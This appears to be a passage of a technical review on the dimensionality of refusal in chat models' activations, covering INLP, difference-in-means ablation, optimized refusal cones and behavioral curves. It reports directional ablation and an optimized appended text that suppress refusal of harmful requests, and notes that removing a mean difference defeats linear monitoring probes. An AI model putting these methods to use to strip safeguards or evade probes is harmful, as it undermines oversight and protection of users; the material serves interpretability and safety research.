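In Llama, refusing, using emoji and writing in capitals each have a count of 22. These behaviors have little in common, so the number probably depends more on what the measurements share (the model, the questions, the averaging and the stopping rule) than on the behavior. That makes it hard to interpret as the dimension of refusal.

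The contrast also does not closely match safety refusal, because the questions are harmless and the two groups differ in an instruction. Since the average includes that instruction's tokens, a classifier can succeed by detecting the words "refuses to answer", whether or not the model is about to refuse.

With the 22 directions removed from Llama, a new linear classifier reached an accuracy of 0.499 on held-out prompts, but two kinds of nonlinear classifier still reached 0.644 and 0.726. So 22 is not the number of directions that hold all the information about the instruction either.

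For the emoji persona, Malik and ElSherief also tracked how much of the difference-in-means vector INLP had removed at each stage. The first classifier's direction had a cosine of 0.76 with that vector, so it accounted for 58% of the vector's squared length. The first five directions accounted for 72%, and all 22 for 90%. Mean projection would have removed 100% in one step. The two-coordinate example shows the same pattern over far fewer steps.

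To test whether the subspace controls behavior, Malik and ElSherief then weakened or strengthened the activations' component within it while the models answered 150 more mathematics questions under the same instruction. The effects on refusal were small, and none was statistically significant. Weakening the component lowered the refusal score by 4.3% in Llama and 1.5% in Qwen, and strengthening it raised the score by 1.1% in Llama and 6.8% in Qwen. The same method lowered Llama's use of emoji by 54% and raised it by 71%, so the intervention can work.

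A single difference-in-means vector lowered the refusal score in Llama by 21.6%, a significant change, but had no clear effect in Qwen. Thus 22 directions that hid the instruction from a linear classifier influenced refusal less than one direction did. The subspace had a stronger effect on harmful requests than on mathematics questions. The range between the weakest and strongest refusal was about 2.6 times as wide on harmful requests, but the range on mathematics questions was very small.

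### Differences between kinds of harm

Malik and ElSherief repeated the extraction with harmful requests from AdvBench in place of mathematics questions, which gave 22 directions. For each of 170 held-out requests, they suppressed the first direction, then the first two together, and so on, and recorded how many it took before the model first stopped refusing. It usually took few directions for requests about fraud, economic harm and cybercrime, and more for requests about physical harm and harassment. The number also varied widely within fraud and cybercrime.

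This might mean that refusals of physical harm are spread over more dimensions. But models already refuse most AdvBench requests without being told to, so the two groups in this contrast differ much more in their instructions than in whether the model refuses. Malik and ElSherief found that the directions from AdvBench steered refusal less than those from the mathematics questions, which they attribute to this similarity between the groups.

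Some of the categories were also very small, with 10 requests for harassment, 11 for disinformation and 15 for economic harm. To compare them with larger ones, the researchers fitted a statistical distribution to each small category and drew extra data points from it, but these points cannot add information about real requests.

Chance may account for some of the recorded numbers as well. The models' replies were partly random, and each request was tried up to 22 times. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of producing a reply that wasn't a refusal, about 68% of requests (1 − 0.95²²) would flip at some point even if the suppression did nothing. Suppressing random directions would show how large this effect is. A request that the model refuses more firmly should also take more suppression to flip, even if all refusals depend on one coordinate.

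### Erasing a label and reversing it

Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *Refusal Beyond a Single Direction*, compared INLP with difference-in-means on safety refusal in five open chat models. They used the INLP directions for nullspace projection, which removes the activations' components along those directions, and for counterfactual flipping, which moves the activations across the classifiers' boundaries. Flipping suppressed refusal about as well as ablating the difference-in-means direction, while nullspace projection was consistently weaker.

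Using only the leading INLP directions kept most of the suppression and left the models' error on ordinary text close to its original level. Most of the directions in the full count therefore contribute little to control, even though each helped a classifier at some stage.

Projection left harmful activations between the harmful and harmless groups, while flipping moved them into the harmless group. Rocchetti and Ferrara suggest that models may encode the absence of a concept differently from its opposite. A single threshold could also explain the difference. Suppose harmful prompts lie at +2 along some direction and harmless ones at −2, measured from the midpoint between the groups, and the model refuses anything above −1. Projection moves a harmful prompt to 0, where the model still refuses it, and flipping moves it to −2, where the model answers.

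### How few directions a classifier needs

Erasure counts the directions that must be removed before every classifier fails. A related measure is the smallest number of directions a classifier needs to work well. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) provides evidence on this measure from 23 languages. The three models tested refused an average of 87.9% of harmful prompts in ten languages that are common on the web, such as English and Chinese, but only 43.9% in six rare ones, such as Amharic and Khmer. The researchers wanted to know whether the models fail to recognize harm in the rare languages or recognize it without refusing.

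They computed one difference-in-means direction from the ten common languages together and scored prompts in every language along it. They measured how well the scores separated harmful from harmless prompts using the AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC exceeded 0.85 for most languages, including some in which the models rarely refused, so one dimension is enough to detect harmfulness fairly well, even across languages. In the common languages, ablating the same direction reduced refusal of harmful prompts to nearly zero in Qwen2.5-7B and to below 15% in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

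Aziz and colleagues also trained a classifier on a ten-dimensional subspace. It has ten dimensions because each of the ten common languages supplied one direction, so the number is not an estimate of how many dimensions harmfulness has. A logistic classifier with ten inputs adds them up with fixed weights, so it still scores each prompt along a single direction of the original space. The subspace only gives it more directions to choose from. On two other safety test sets, the wider choice helped in Llama. In Qwen and Gemma, the single difference-in-means direction gave the best results, after the researchers had adjusted its threshold with one harmful and one harmless example from the language concerned.

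The same reasoning applies to any rank sweep, in which a researcher gives a linear classifier one direction, then two, then three, and looks for the point where accuracy levels off. With the features (*S* + *N*, *N*), the difference-in-means direction alone gives 75% accuracy, and adding the second coordinate raises it to 100%. The sweep therefore returns two, even though the perfect classifier uses only one direction, (1, −1), which it needs both coordinates to form. A sweep measures how many of the proposed directions are needed before their span contains a good one, and that number depends on how the researcher chose and ordered them.

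A good classifier direction may fail to control refusal. Aziz and colleagues used their ten-dimensional classifier to decide when to add the difference-in-means direction to a model's activations. Qwen still answered some harmful prompts in rare languages. For 67.8% of these, the classifier had correctly labeled the prompt as harmful and the researchers had already added the direction. To count the directions that control refusal, researchers need to test the model's behavior, as Wang and colleagues did.

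### What a declared count can show

Jin and colleagues argue that a count is meaningful only together with the procedure that produced it. They do not recommend abandoning INLP, but they argue that researchers should report the classifier, its penalty, the sample, the stopping rule and the metric. The metric determines which directions are perpendicular and therefore what else a removal changes.

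Some metrics make the count independent of the coordinates. One uses the covariance of the activations, in effect rescaling them to vary equally in all directions before INLP begins. Jin and colleagues prove that every step then has the same result in any coordinate system, provided the classifier and its penalty change consistently with the coordinates. In their eight-dimensional simulation, this metric gave the correct count of two every time.

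For a two-way label, however, the rescaling makes the count uninformative. After it, a least-squares classifier's direction coincides with the difference in class means, so removing that direction makes the means equal. The count is therefore one, for the same reason that LEACE needs only one direction, and any higher count comes from the metric, the type of classifier or sampling error.

The metric used to remove a direction strongly affects the result on real activations. Jin and colleagues trained classifiers on the activations of V-JEPA 2, a video model, to detect whether a hand was touching an object. After they removed one direction with the ordinary metric, a new classifier still had an AUC of 0.827. When they used a covariance-based metric on the same images and labels, the AUC after one removal was 0.586.

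With the ordinary metric, a declared count is an upper bound. If a classifier fails on new prompts after 22 directions are removed, hiding the label from that kind of classifier takes at most 22. This bound adds little for a two-way label, because removing one direction is known to be enough. Counts are more useful for comparing several contrasts in the same model under one procedure, as long as the researcher also checks how much they vary between samples. In the four-dimensional simulation with *a* = 0, the correct number of steps was one, but the procedure took a second step in 45% of runs with 500 examples and in none with 4,000.

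For monitoring, the count also shows how many linear probes a developer could train in succession if an attacker blocked each one's direction in turn. Even when the count is high, an attacker could defeat all linear probes at that layer at once, apart from estimation error, by removing the difference in means.

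## Directions and cones found by gradient optimization

Researchers who derive directions from recorded activations, using averages, principal components or classifiers, must then check whether those directions control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues instead specified how a refusal direction should affect a model's replies, then searched for vectors with that effect. They call this method refusal direction optimization.

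### Optimizing one direction

The search starts from a random vector and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. At each step, the algorithm checks whether the vector meets the conditions for every direction in a refusal cone. Adding the vector should make the model refuse harmless prompts, and ablating it should make the model answer harmful prompts without changing its predictions on harmless ones.

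An error score measures how far the outputs are from these results. Its gradient shows how the score would change if each entry of the vector changed slightly, so the algorithm can adjust every entry to lower the score. It repeats this until the score stops improving.

Wollschläger and colleagues ran the search on seven chat models, using 1,184 harmful prompts from a collection of safety test sets and as many harmless ones from Alpaca. On JailbreakBench's harmful prompts, ablating the optimized direction had about the same effect as ablating the difference-in-means direction. Compliance rates were 80.3% and 79.7%, respectively, in Llama 3 8B, and 75.7% and 76.2% in Qwen 2.5 14B.

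Ablating the optimized direction damaged other abilities less than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Llama 3 8B normally scores 52.8 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered the score to 48.7, while ablating the optimized direction lowered it to 51.0. Averaged across models, the loss was about 40% smaller with the optimized direction. The difference-in-means direction therefore probably partly represents things that have little to do with refusal, as expected when harmful and harmless prompts also differ in topic.

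The two methods are not fully independent, however. The search needs examples of the refusals and answers the model should produce, and Wollschläger and colleagues generated these by adding or ablating the difference-in-means direction. The search therefore looks for vectors that reproduce that direction's effects, and it could miss a mechanism that produces a different kind of refusal. The researchers suggest using more varied targets or a judge's score to find such mechanisms.

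### From a direction to a cone

To find a refusal cone, the algorithm adjusts *N* perpendicular unit vectors together. It scores both these basis vectors and random mixtures of them with non-negative weights, so that directions inside the cone must also control refusal. After each step, it makes the basis vectors perpendicular again.

The optimization always returns *N* vectors, so a separate test is needed to check whether all *N* dimensions of the cone control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 random directions from each cone, ablated them one at a time, and recorded the compliance rate for each. If every direction in the cone controls refusal, even the weakest of the 256 should produce a high compliance rate. They repeated this for cones of increasing dimension and looked for the dimension at which the compliance rates for the weakest directions began to fall. They set no numerical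 cut-off, so the estimated number of dimensions depends on how much decline a reader accepts.

Random sampling can overstate how well a cone's directions control refusal. Control tends to fail first at the basis vectors, which form the cone's edges, but few samples land near the edges of a high-dimensional cone. In two dimensions, about 102 of 256 evenly drawn directions lie within 18 degrees of a basis vector, but in five dimensions only about 5 do. The weakest sampled direction may therefore be considerably stronger than the weakest direction in the cone.

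The choice of basis adds to this problem. Wollschläger and colleagues preferred a basis in which every vector controlled refusal, but when the search found none, they kept the basis whose sampled directions worked best. Some of the cones they plot may therefore have basis vectors that don't control refusal, which the definition doesn't allow.

### Cones in seven models

Wollschläger and colleagues report cones of up to five dimensions in all seven models they tested, which come from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew. Among the Qwen 2.5 models, which had 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, this decline was faster in the smaller ones.

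They suggest that larger models have more room for distinct refusal directions, since activations have 5,120 entries in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the smallest. But even 1,536 dimensions allow 1,536 perpendicular directions, far more than five, so room alone is not a convincing explanation. Labunets links perpendicular refusal directions to the updates a model receives while it learns to refuse, and finds that narrow refusal data produces nearly one-dimensional refusal. If so, training data could matter more than model size.

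The limit on cone dimension is clearest in Gemma 2 2B, where the weakest directions deteriorated sharply when the cone grew from four dimensions to five. In another experiment, the researchers sampled several directions from a cone for each harmful prompt, ablated each direction separately, and scored the prompt by its most successful attempt. Compliance rose with the cone's dimension up to four and then leveled off.

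Several attempts can raise compliance through luck alone, so Wollschläger and colleagues also gave the single optimized direction the same number of attempts, with some randomness in the replies. Using different directions worked better with few attempts, but the randomness mattered more with many. They conclude that the directions affect complementary parts of refusal.

They suggest that the plateau at four dimensions arises either because Gemma 2 2B has no larger cone or because the algorithm failed to find another suitable basis vector. In the second case, four is only a lower bound on the dimension of the model's largest cone. They also cannot rule out that undiscovered regions of activation space control refusal, so refusal may have more dimensions in total than any cone they found.

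Inducing refusal was easier than suppressing it. In the Qwen 2.5 models, adding most directions still made the model refuse harmless prompts, even in high-dimensional cones where ablating many of them had only a weak effect. An estimate of the dimension based on addition alone would therefore be higher. Other researchers have since used optimized cones. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* uses them as a baseline, and *Minionese* (2026) fits them across languages and finds that cross-lingual refusal is effectively one-dimensional.

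Perpendicular directions can still influence each other, so Wollschläger and colleagues also searched for representationally independent ones. They added a penalty whenever ablating one direction changed the activations' cosine with another. They found a direction independent of the difference-in-means direction, then one independent of both, and so on. Ablating each one suppressed refusal more than ablating a random vector, but the effect declined along the series. This may mean that the models have only a few such directions, but they point out that the optimization also gets harder because each new direction has to satisfy more constraints. Results varied so much between runs that they trained five candidates for each direction and kept the best, so the length of the series is not a reliable count of independent directions either.

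### How one mechanism can produce a cone

The toy model showed that a two-dimensional cone can exist even when a model uses only one coordinate, and the same is possible in any number of dimensions. Suppose a model refuses if and only if the component of its activation along a unit vector **u** exceeds a threshold. Let **b**₁, …, **b**_N be perpendicular unit vectors that each have a dot product of 1/√*N* with **u**. In three dimensions, these could be the edges of a cube that meet at one corner, with **u** along the cube's diagonal from that corner.

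Any unit vector in the cone has the form

**r** = λ₁**b**₁ + … + λ_N**b**_N

where no λ is negative and their squares add up to 1. Its overlap with **u** is

**u** · **r** = (λ₁ + … + λ_N)/√*N* ≥ 1/√*N*

The inequality holds because squaring λ₁ + … + λ_N gives the sum of the squares, which is 1, plus products that cannot be negative. The overlap is smallest at the basis vectors and rises to 1 in the middle of the cone, where **r** equals **u**.

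Adding any direction in the cone therefore raises the component along **u** by at least 1/√*N* times as much as adding **u** at the same strength. In a four-dimensional cone, the weakest direction raises it half as much. If that is enough to cross the threshold, every direction in the cone induces refusal, even though the model has only one mechanism.

Ablation is a stricter test. If the part of the activation inside the cone's subspace lies along **u**, ablating **r** removes a fraction (**u** · **r**)² of the activation's component along **u**. When **r** is a basis vector, this fraction is only 1/*N*.

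| Cone dimension | Push along **u** from adding the weakest direction | Share of **u** removed by ablating the weakest direction | Average share removed across the cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 71% | 50% | 82% |
| 3 | 58% | 33% | 76% |
| 4 | 50% | 25% | 73% |
| 5 | 45% | 20% | 71% |

The average in the last column is (1 + (*N* − 1) × 2/π)/*N* for directions drawn evenly from the cone. No other arrangement gives the weakest basis vector a larger overlap with **u**. The squared overlaps of *N* perpendicular unit vectors with **u** add up to at most 1, so at least one of them must be 1/*N* or smaller.

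This simple model accounts for much of what Wollschläger and colleagues observed. Typical directions remain effective as the cone grows, while the weakest ones fail, starting at the cone's edges. Inducing refusal is also easier than suppressing it, because 1/√*N* shrinks more slowly than 1/*N*.

The refusal threshold can also limit the cone's dimension. Suppose harmful prompts have a component of 10 along **u** and the model refuses above 7.8. Ablating a basis vector of a four-dimensional cone reduces the component to 7.5, so the model answers, but in a five-dimensional cone the same ablation reduces it only to 8, so the model still refuses. The largest possible cone would then have four dimensions because of how far harmful prompts lie above the threshold, regardless of how many mechanisms the model has.

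The limit on squared overlaps could also explain why the series of independent directions declines. If the difference-in-means direction has most of the overlap with **u**, all directions perpendicular to it can together have only the remainder. Independence is not the same as being perpendicular, but the limit should roughly apply to nearly perpendicular directions. A single threshold would also explain why ablating several independent directions together suppressed more refusal than ablating one. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such improvement, as expected if those directions nearly coincide.

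The simple model does not explain some other results. It does not predict that smaller Qwen models would lose their cones sooner, although harmful prompts might lie further above the threshold in those models. Trying several directions per prompt helped, although under the simple model the direction closest to **u** would be the best one for every prompt. In Gemma 2 2B, adding the optimized direction balanced refusal of harmful and harmless prompts as well as or better than adding the difference-in-means direction. If only the component along **u** mattered, both directions would give the same balance once their strengths were matched.

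If one mechanism of this kind explains a five-dimensional cone, removing a fifth of the component along **u** must be enough to end refusal. Researchers could test this by comparing ablation of each basis vector with partial ablation of the best single direction. If the partial ablation left refusal intact while ablating each basis vector suppressed it, this version of the one-mechanism explanation would be wrong.

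Even that result would not prove that there are several mechanisms, because an activation may have other components along the ablated direction. Suppose it has a component of 4 along **u** and 8 along a perpendicular axis that does not affect later layers. Ablating the direction halfway between the two subtracts 6 from each component, leaving −2 and 2. The direction's overlap of 0.71 with **u** would suggest a 50% loss along **u**, but the actual loss is 150%. Gradient optimization can find such directions because it selects only for the effect on the output. If the component along the perpendicular axis varied between prompts, the most effective direction would vary too, which could explain why trying several directions helps.

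### Pathways a model does not normally use

In that example, the ignored component amplified an intervention on a mechanism the model uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that an optimized direction can also work through a pathway the model never uses by itself. They studied subspace patching, in which a researcher runs a model on one prompt but replaces the component of an activation along some direction with its value from another prompt. Even if the output changes to match the other prompt, this is not enough to show that the direction carries the relevant information.

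Their counterexample is a network that copies its input. From a number *x* it computes three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*). The output is twice hidden value 2 plus hidden value 3, which equals *x*. Hidden value 1 has no effect on the output, and hidden value 2 could affect it but is always 0. For an input of 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1). Replacing their component along (1, 1, 0) with the one from an input of 5 adds 2 to hidden values 1 and 2, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had changed to 5, even though the patch did not change hidden value 3, which normally carries the signal.

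Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, on a task that requires choosing the correct name from two. Patching along a direction they optimized inside one MLP closed 46.7% of the gap between the names' scores on average. When they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output, patching closed only 13.5%. Patching the MLP's entire hidden activation slightly widened the gap. They note that the same reasoning applies to an intervention that subtracts a component, as directional ablation does.

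Refusal directions are less exposed to this problem because researchers look for them in the residual stream. A signal can bypass an MLP, but everything earlier layers compute for a token passes through that token's residual stream. In GPT-2, a direction optimized in the residual stream closed 140.7% of the gap, enough to reverse the model's preference. It still closed 127.5% after removal of the part ignored by the attention heads responsible for the task. Makelov and colleagues recommend optimizing in the residual stream and confirming a direction's role by other means.

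Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling such directions illusions. In their view, the directions reveal facts about how a network represents information, and it is normal for activations to vary in ways that later layers ignore. They also argue that the test for an illusion rejects good directions. Their example is hidden value 3 in the copying network, which carries the signal. Patching along only the part of this direction that the output reads gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test classifies the direction as an illusion.

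Their calculation leaves that part shorter than a unit vector. Rescaling it to length 1 restores the output of 5, but the same happens with the suspicious direction (1, 1, 0), because a network with a single output depends on only one direction. With or without rescaling, the test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network, so the objection holds for this example.

Wu and colleagues are also unconvinced by the GPT-2 evidence, because the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues argue in their paper that several components usually contribute to an answer, so half the gap is a large share for one component. The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest, and Atticus Geiger co-authored both Wu and colleagues' reply and the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

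Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common interventions, including those based on differences between means, often produce activations that a model would not produce by itself. They consider this harmless when the change has no effect on later layers, but potentially misleading when it activates a hidden pathway. Unusual activations do not undermine the finding that a direction can control refusal, but they weaken the claim that the direction belongs to the model's own refusal mechanism.

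Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how readily optimization finds such pathways by planting some in four language models. The planted pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and Liu and Chen switched them off to see which interventions depended on them. In one task, the models had to continue a sentence with "he" or "she". For the three types of pathway that push neurons outside their usual activity, 81% to 100% of successful interventions with optimized directions on this task worked mainly through the planted pathways. The share was far lower for a fourth type, which kept every neuron within its normal range.

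In another experiment, which resembles the search for further refusal directions, Liu and Chen excluded the direction the model actually uses, along with the 32 leading principal components, and optimized again. On the pronoun task, the new directions still succeeded in about 8% to 26% of cases, and at least 76% of those successes depended on the same three types of planted pathway. Finding another direction that works after excluding the known ones is therefore not good evidence by itself of a second natural mechanism.

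It is less clear how often such pathways occur in ordinary models. In the unmodified Pythia-6.9B, Liu and Chen excluded the direction found by ordinary optimization and one principal component. New directions then succeeded 2,232 times, never by relying on neurons working outside their usual range, so the genuine signal in that model probably extends over several directions. In the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 successes on the verb task did rely on such neurons. This matters for refusal because the model's chat version is one of those with reported cones. But the tasks did not involve refusal, and the test almost never detects pathways whose neurons all stay within their usual range.

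Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether any input can affect the first representationally independent direction, since a model could hardly use a direction that no prompt affects. They used an automated search to find text that, when appended to harmful prompts, would both weaken the activations' alignment with the direction and make the model comply. The appended text weakened the alignment significantly, and the model complied with 36% of the requests, a rate similar to that from ablating the direction.

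Input text can therefore change the activations' component along the direction. This is weaker evidence that the model normally uses the direction to refuse, because the search also optimized directly for compliance, and the text may have changed several other things that affect refusal. The optimized text is also unlike what users normally write. Ordinary prompts would provide a better test. If the model normally uses the direction to refuse, the component along it should help predict which requests the model refuses among those of similar harmfulness.

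## Counting directions by their effect on behavior

Gradient optimization uses a model's behavior to find directions, but researchers can also use behavior to count how many directions found by another method are needed to control refusal. They rank the directions and, for each size *k*, form the subspace spanned by the first *k*. They ablate this subspace while the model responds to harmful prompts, or add directions from it while the model responds to harmless ones, and record the share of prompts on which the behavior changes. A plot of this share against *k* is called a behavioral curve, and the estimated dimension is the *k* at which the curve stops rising.

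The estimate depends on how the directions are ranked. In the toy model with fraud and violence prompts, ranking them by singular value decomposition gives a curve that levels off at two directions, although the model uses only one coordinate.

### Curves from self-organizing maps

Piras and colleagues measured something close to a behavioral curve in eight chat models. For each model they had 16 directions from a self-organizing map, and for each *k* from 2 to 7 they searched for the set whose joint ablation gave the highest compliance rate on validation prompts. They then tested that set on 159 prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. These are the compliance rates for five of the models, with ordinary difference-in-means as the single direction:

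| Model | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 5 | *k* = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 88.1% | 89.3% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.1% | 82.4% | 86.2% | 86.2% | 88.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.9% | 93.1% | 93.7% | 95.6% | 95.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 7.5% | 25.8% | 54.7% | 59.1% |
| Mistral 7B with an extra defense | 5.0% | 16.4% | 20.1% | 25.8% | 18.3% |

These results suggest that refusal has about one dimension in Qwen 2.5 3B, two in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and five or more in Llama 2 7B. The estimate for Gemma is too high because the first direction was a poor one. In the same test, Gemma complied with 91.8% of the requests after Piras and colleagues ablated a single direction found by gradient optimization, so one dimension is nearly enough. The difference-in-means baseline also varies between studies. Arditi and colleagues reported a compliance rate of 22.6%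 after ablating the difference-in-means direction in Llama 2 7B, but Piras and colleagues could not reproduce this result.

The comparison also favors larger sets over single directions, because the search could pick the best pair or triple out of 16 directions, but the *k* = 1 column does not show the best single one. For *k* = 7, the search tried at most 512 of the 11,440 possible sets, which may be why the rate in the defended Mistral model fell between *k* = 5 and *k* = 7. Small gains at the top of a curve also mean little. For example, Llama 3 8B's rise from 86.2% to 88.1% amounts to three prompts.

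### The definition of steering dimensionality

Wang and colleagues turn the leveling-off point into a definition. They calculate two scores for a subspace of size *k*:

*S*_add(*k*) = share of replies that refuse and are coherent, after addition

*S*_abl(*k*) = share of replies that do not refuse and are coherent, after ablation

A behavior is *t*-dimensionally steerable if both scores meet two conditions:

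- Monotonicity: *S*(*k* + 1) ≥ *S*(*k*) whenever 1 ≤ *k* < *t*.
- Saturation: *S*(*k*) ≈ *S*(*t*) whenever *k* ≥ *t*.

A language model judges whether each reply is coherent, and rejects those that are stuck in repetition, largely nonsensical or without any relevant content. This requirement matters most for ablation, because gibberish would otherwise count as a successful non-refusal. Suppose that ablating one direction stops 90 of 100 refusals and leaves every reply coherent, while ablating five stops all 100 but turns 30 replies into gibberish. The score then falls from 0.90 to 0.70, because the 30 incoherent replies don't count.

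The two conditions don't set a minimum score, so a subspace that scores 0 at every *k* meets both with *t* = 1. Wang and colleagues also require control to be "reliable", so someone still has to decide what level counts as reliable.

The additive score has a further limitation. Adding *k* directions **v**₁, …, **v**ₖ with strengths *a*₁, …, *a*ₖ gives

**x**′ = **x** + (*a*₁**v**₁ + … + *a*ₖ**v**ₖ)

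Wang and colleagues choose the strengths on validation prompts and use the same ones for every test prompt, so the sum in parentheses is one fixed vector, and adding that vector alone has the same effect. If the additive curve rises with *k*, the early directions were poor, but some single direction can still match the effect of the larger subspace. Ablating two perpendicular directions removes two coordinates, which no single ablation can do, so only the ablation curve can provide evidence that controlling refusal takes more than one dimension.

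### Safety refusals and instructed refusals

Wang and colleagues compared two kinds of refusal in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. They studied safety refusals with 200 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, and refusal in general with 200 pairs of replies to harmless questions. Each pair of replies had one refusal and one helpful answer that the model had written under instructions. They used clustering, principal component analysis and singular value decomposition to build subspaces of 1, 2, 3 and 5 dimensions from each set of pairs.

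They tested addition on 50 harmless questions and ablation on 50 prompts in each of four settings, sampling three replies per prompt:

- harmful requests alone
- harmful requests with an instruction to refuse harmful requests
- harmful requests with an instruction to refuse everything
- harmless questions with an instruction to refuse everything

With the safety contrast, one direction was enough to control refusal in both models. Adding it induced refusal almost as well as adding several, and ablating it suppressed refusal of harmful requests, whether or not the models were instructed to refuse them. Wang and colleagues conclude that safety refusal can be steered along one dimension. Piras and colleagues' result of 88.1% with one direction in Qwen 2.5 3B supports this.

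All three ways of building the subspace worked in Qwen, but principal component analysis failed in Llama, probably because it centers the data. It can still work if harmful prompts vary in how far they lie along the refusal direction, because centering preserves that variation.

The evidence for saturation is weaker than the evidence that one direction works. In Qwen, ablating three or five directions made replies incoherent and lowered the score, so the ablation curve is informative only at *k* = 1 and *k* = 2. The samples are also small. For a true rate of 50%, the standard error is 4 to 7 percentage points, depending on how similar the three replies to each prompt are, so a second direction that added five points could easily go unnoticed.

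Ablating the safety subspaces did little to stop the models from refusing when instructed to refuse everything. Ablating the subspaces from the general contrast worked no better. In Llama, the additive curve for clustering leveled off at about three dimensions, but ablating even five had little effect in any of the four settings. In Qwen, ablation did change how often the model refused, but it made many replies incoherent. Wang and colleagues infer that general refusal has a much richer geometry than safety refusal.

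### High dimension, poor contrast or entanglement

The Llama results suggest that the five-dimensional subspace from the general contrast failed on plain harmful requests because it missed the direction that controls those refusals, not because general refusal needs more than five dimensions. One direction from the safety contrast suppresses the same refusals, so they cannot require more than five dimensions. Instructed refusal might have a separate mechanism, which would explain the failure, but then the subspace should have worked on harmless questions with an instruction to refuse, and it did not.

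A likely cause is where Wang and colleagues measured the general contrast. They read each activation at the last token of the text, which is the end of the prompt in the safety contrast, just before the model replies, but the end of a finished reply in the general contrast, after the model has already refused. The difference measured after the reply may represent features of the preceding text more than any decision to refuse. Adding such a vector could still push a model toward writing refusals, even if ablating it does not prevent them.

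Entanglement with other abilities is a better explanation for Qwen. A model instructed not to explain nuclear fusion probably refuses using much of the same machinery it uses to follow other instructions. Ablating enough of this machinery to stop the refusal would also damage the reply. But ablating the larger safety subspaces also made Qwen incoherent, so removing several leading directions may damage the model whatever they represent.

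The intervention may also have been incomplete. Wang and colleagues ablated only in the middle layers, and the instruction stayed in the prompt, so later layers could still attend to it. Malik and ElSherief found that a single dimension has some influence on instructed refusal with mathematics questions in Llama-3-8B. The failure at five dimensions is therefore better evidence about this contrast and intervention than about how many dimensions general refusal occupies.

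### Subspaces from a kernel classifier

In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Thomas Winninger obtained much higher counts for safety refusal. He ranked directions with a kernel classifier. This classifier scores a new activation by its similarity to each training activation, so it can draw a curved boundary between harmful and harmless prompts.

At any activation, the gradient **g** of the classifier's score is the direction in which the score rises fastest. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, while a curved boundary gives different gradients in different places. The method averages their products over all *n* training activations:

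**M** = (**g**₁**g**₁ᵀ + … + **g**ₙ**g**ₙᵀ)/*n*

The eigenvectors of **M** with the largest eigenvalues are the directions along which the score changes most. The method then refits the classifier, giving distances along these directions more weight, and repeats the cycle several times.

Suppose two activations have gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1). **M** then has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the eigenvalue is 9 for axis 1 and 1 for axis 2. If both gradients were (3, 1), the second eigenvalue would be 0. The number of large eigenvalues therefore reflects how much the boundary curves. Only an intervention can show whether the model uses the extra directions.

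Winninger trained the classifier on 500 pairs of prompts in English, French, Chinese and Japanese, each matching a harmful prompt with a harmless one of similar topic and wording. He ablated directions in Qwen 2.5 7B and in four sizes of Qwen 3, a family of reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. He used two language models to judge whether each reply to a harmful request both accepted the request and supplied harmful information.

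For comparison, he also ablated the difference-in-means direction, refusal cones, and difference-in-means directions from separate topic clusters. The table gives the compliance rates in Qwen 3 8B and the dimension each method would imply if refusal counted as controlled at 50%, 70% or 90% compliance.

| Method | *k* = 1 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 5 | Dimension at 50% | Dimension at 70% | Dimension at 90% |
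|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel classifier | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 3 | 5 | Not reached |
| Refusal cone | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.34 | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| Topic clusters | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.37 | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| Difference-in-means | 0.07 | – | – | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

The same model can therefore have a dimension of 3, a dimension of 5, or no measurable dimension up to 5. Winninger did not test *k* = 2 or *k* = 4, so a 3 in the table means two or three directions and a 5 means four or five.

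In Qwen 3 14B, none of the methods came close to controlling refusal. With five directions, the kernel classifier reached 0.19 and the topic clusters reached 0.12. The difference-in-means direction reached 0.06. Winninger lacked the computing power to fit refusal cones to this model. The edited model also lost accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and he could not explain why.

A single direction worked much better in the other models. Across the four methods, it gave compliance rates of 0.73 to 0.80 in Qwen 3 1.7B, 0.62 to 0.77 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.45 to 0.52 in Qwen 3 4B. Winninger suggests that larger models encode refusal in more dimensions. But this trend depends partly on the threshold. In Qwen 3 4B, the kernel classifier and the refusal cone both reached 0.52 with one direction, so both give a dimension of 1 at a 50% threshold but would give 3 at 55%.

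Looking for a plateau does not avoid the problem. The kernel classifier's curve in Qwen 3 8B was still rising at *k* = 5, so it gives no dimension under the saturation condition. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the rates were 0.77, 0.75 and 0.96 at *k* = 1, 3 and 5. Testing only up to three directions would have shown saturation at one and missed the rise at five.

### Random directions and other controls

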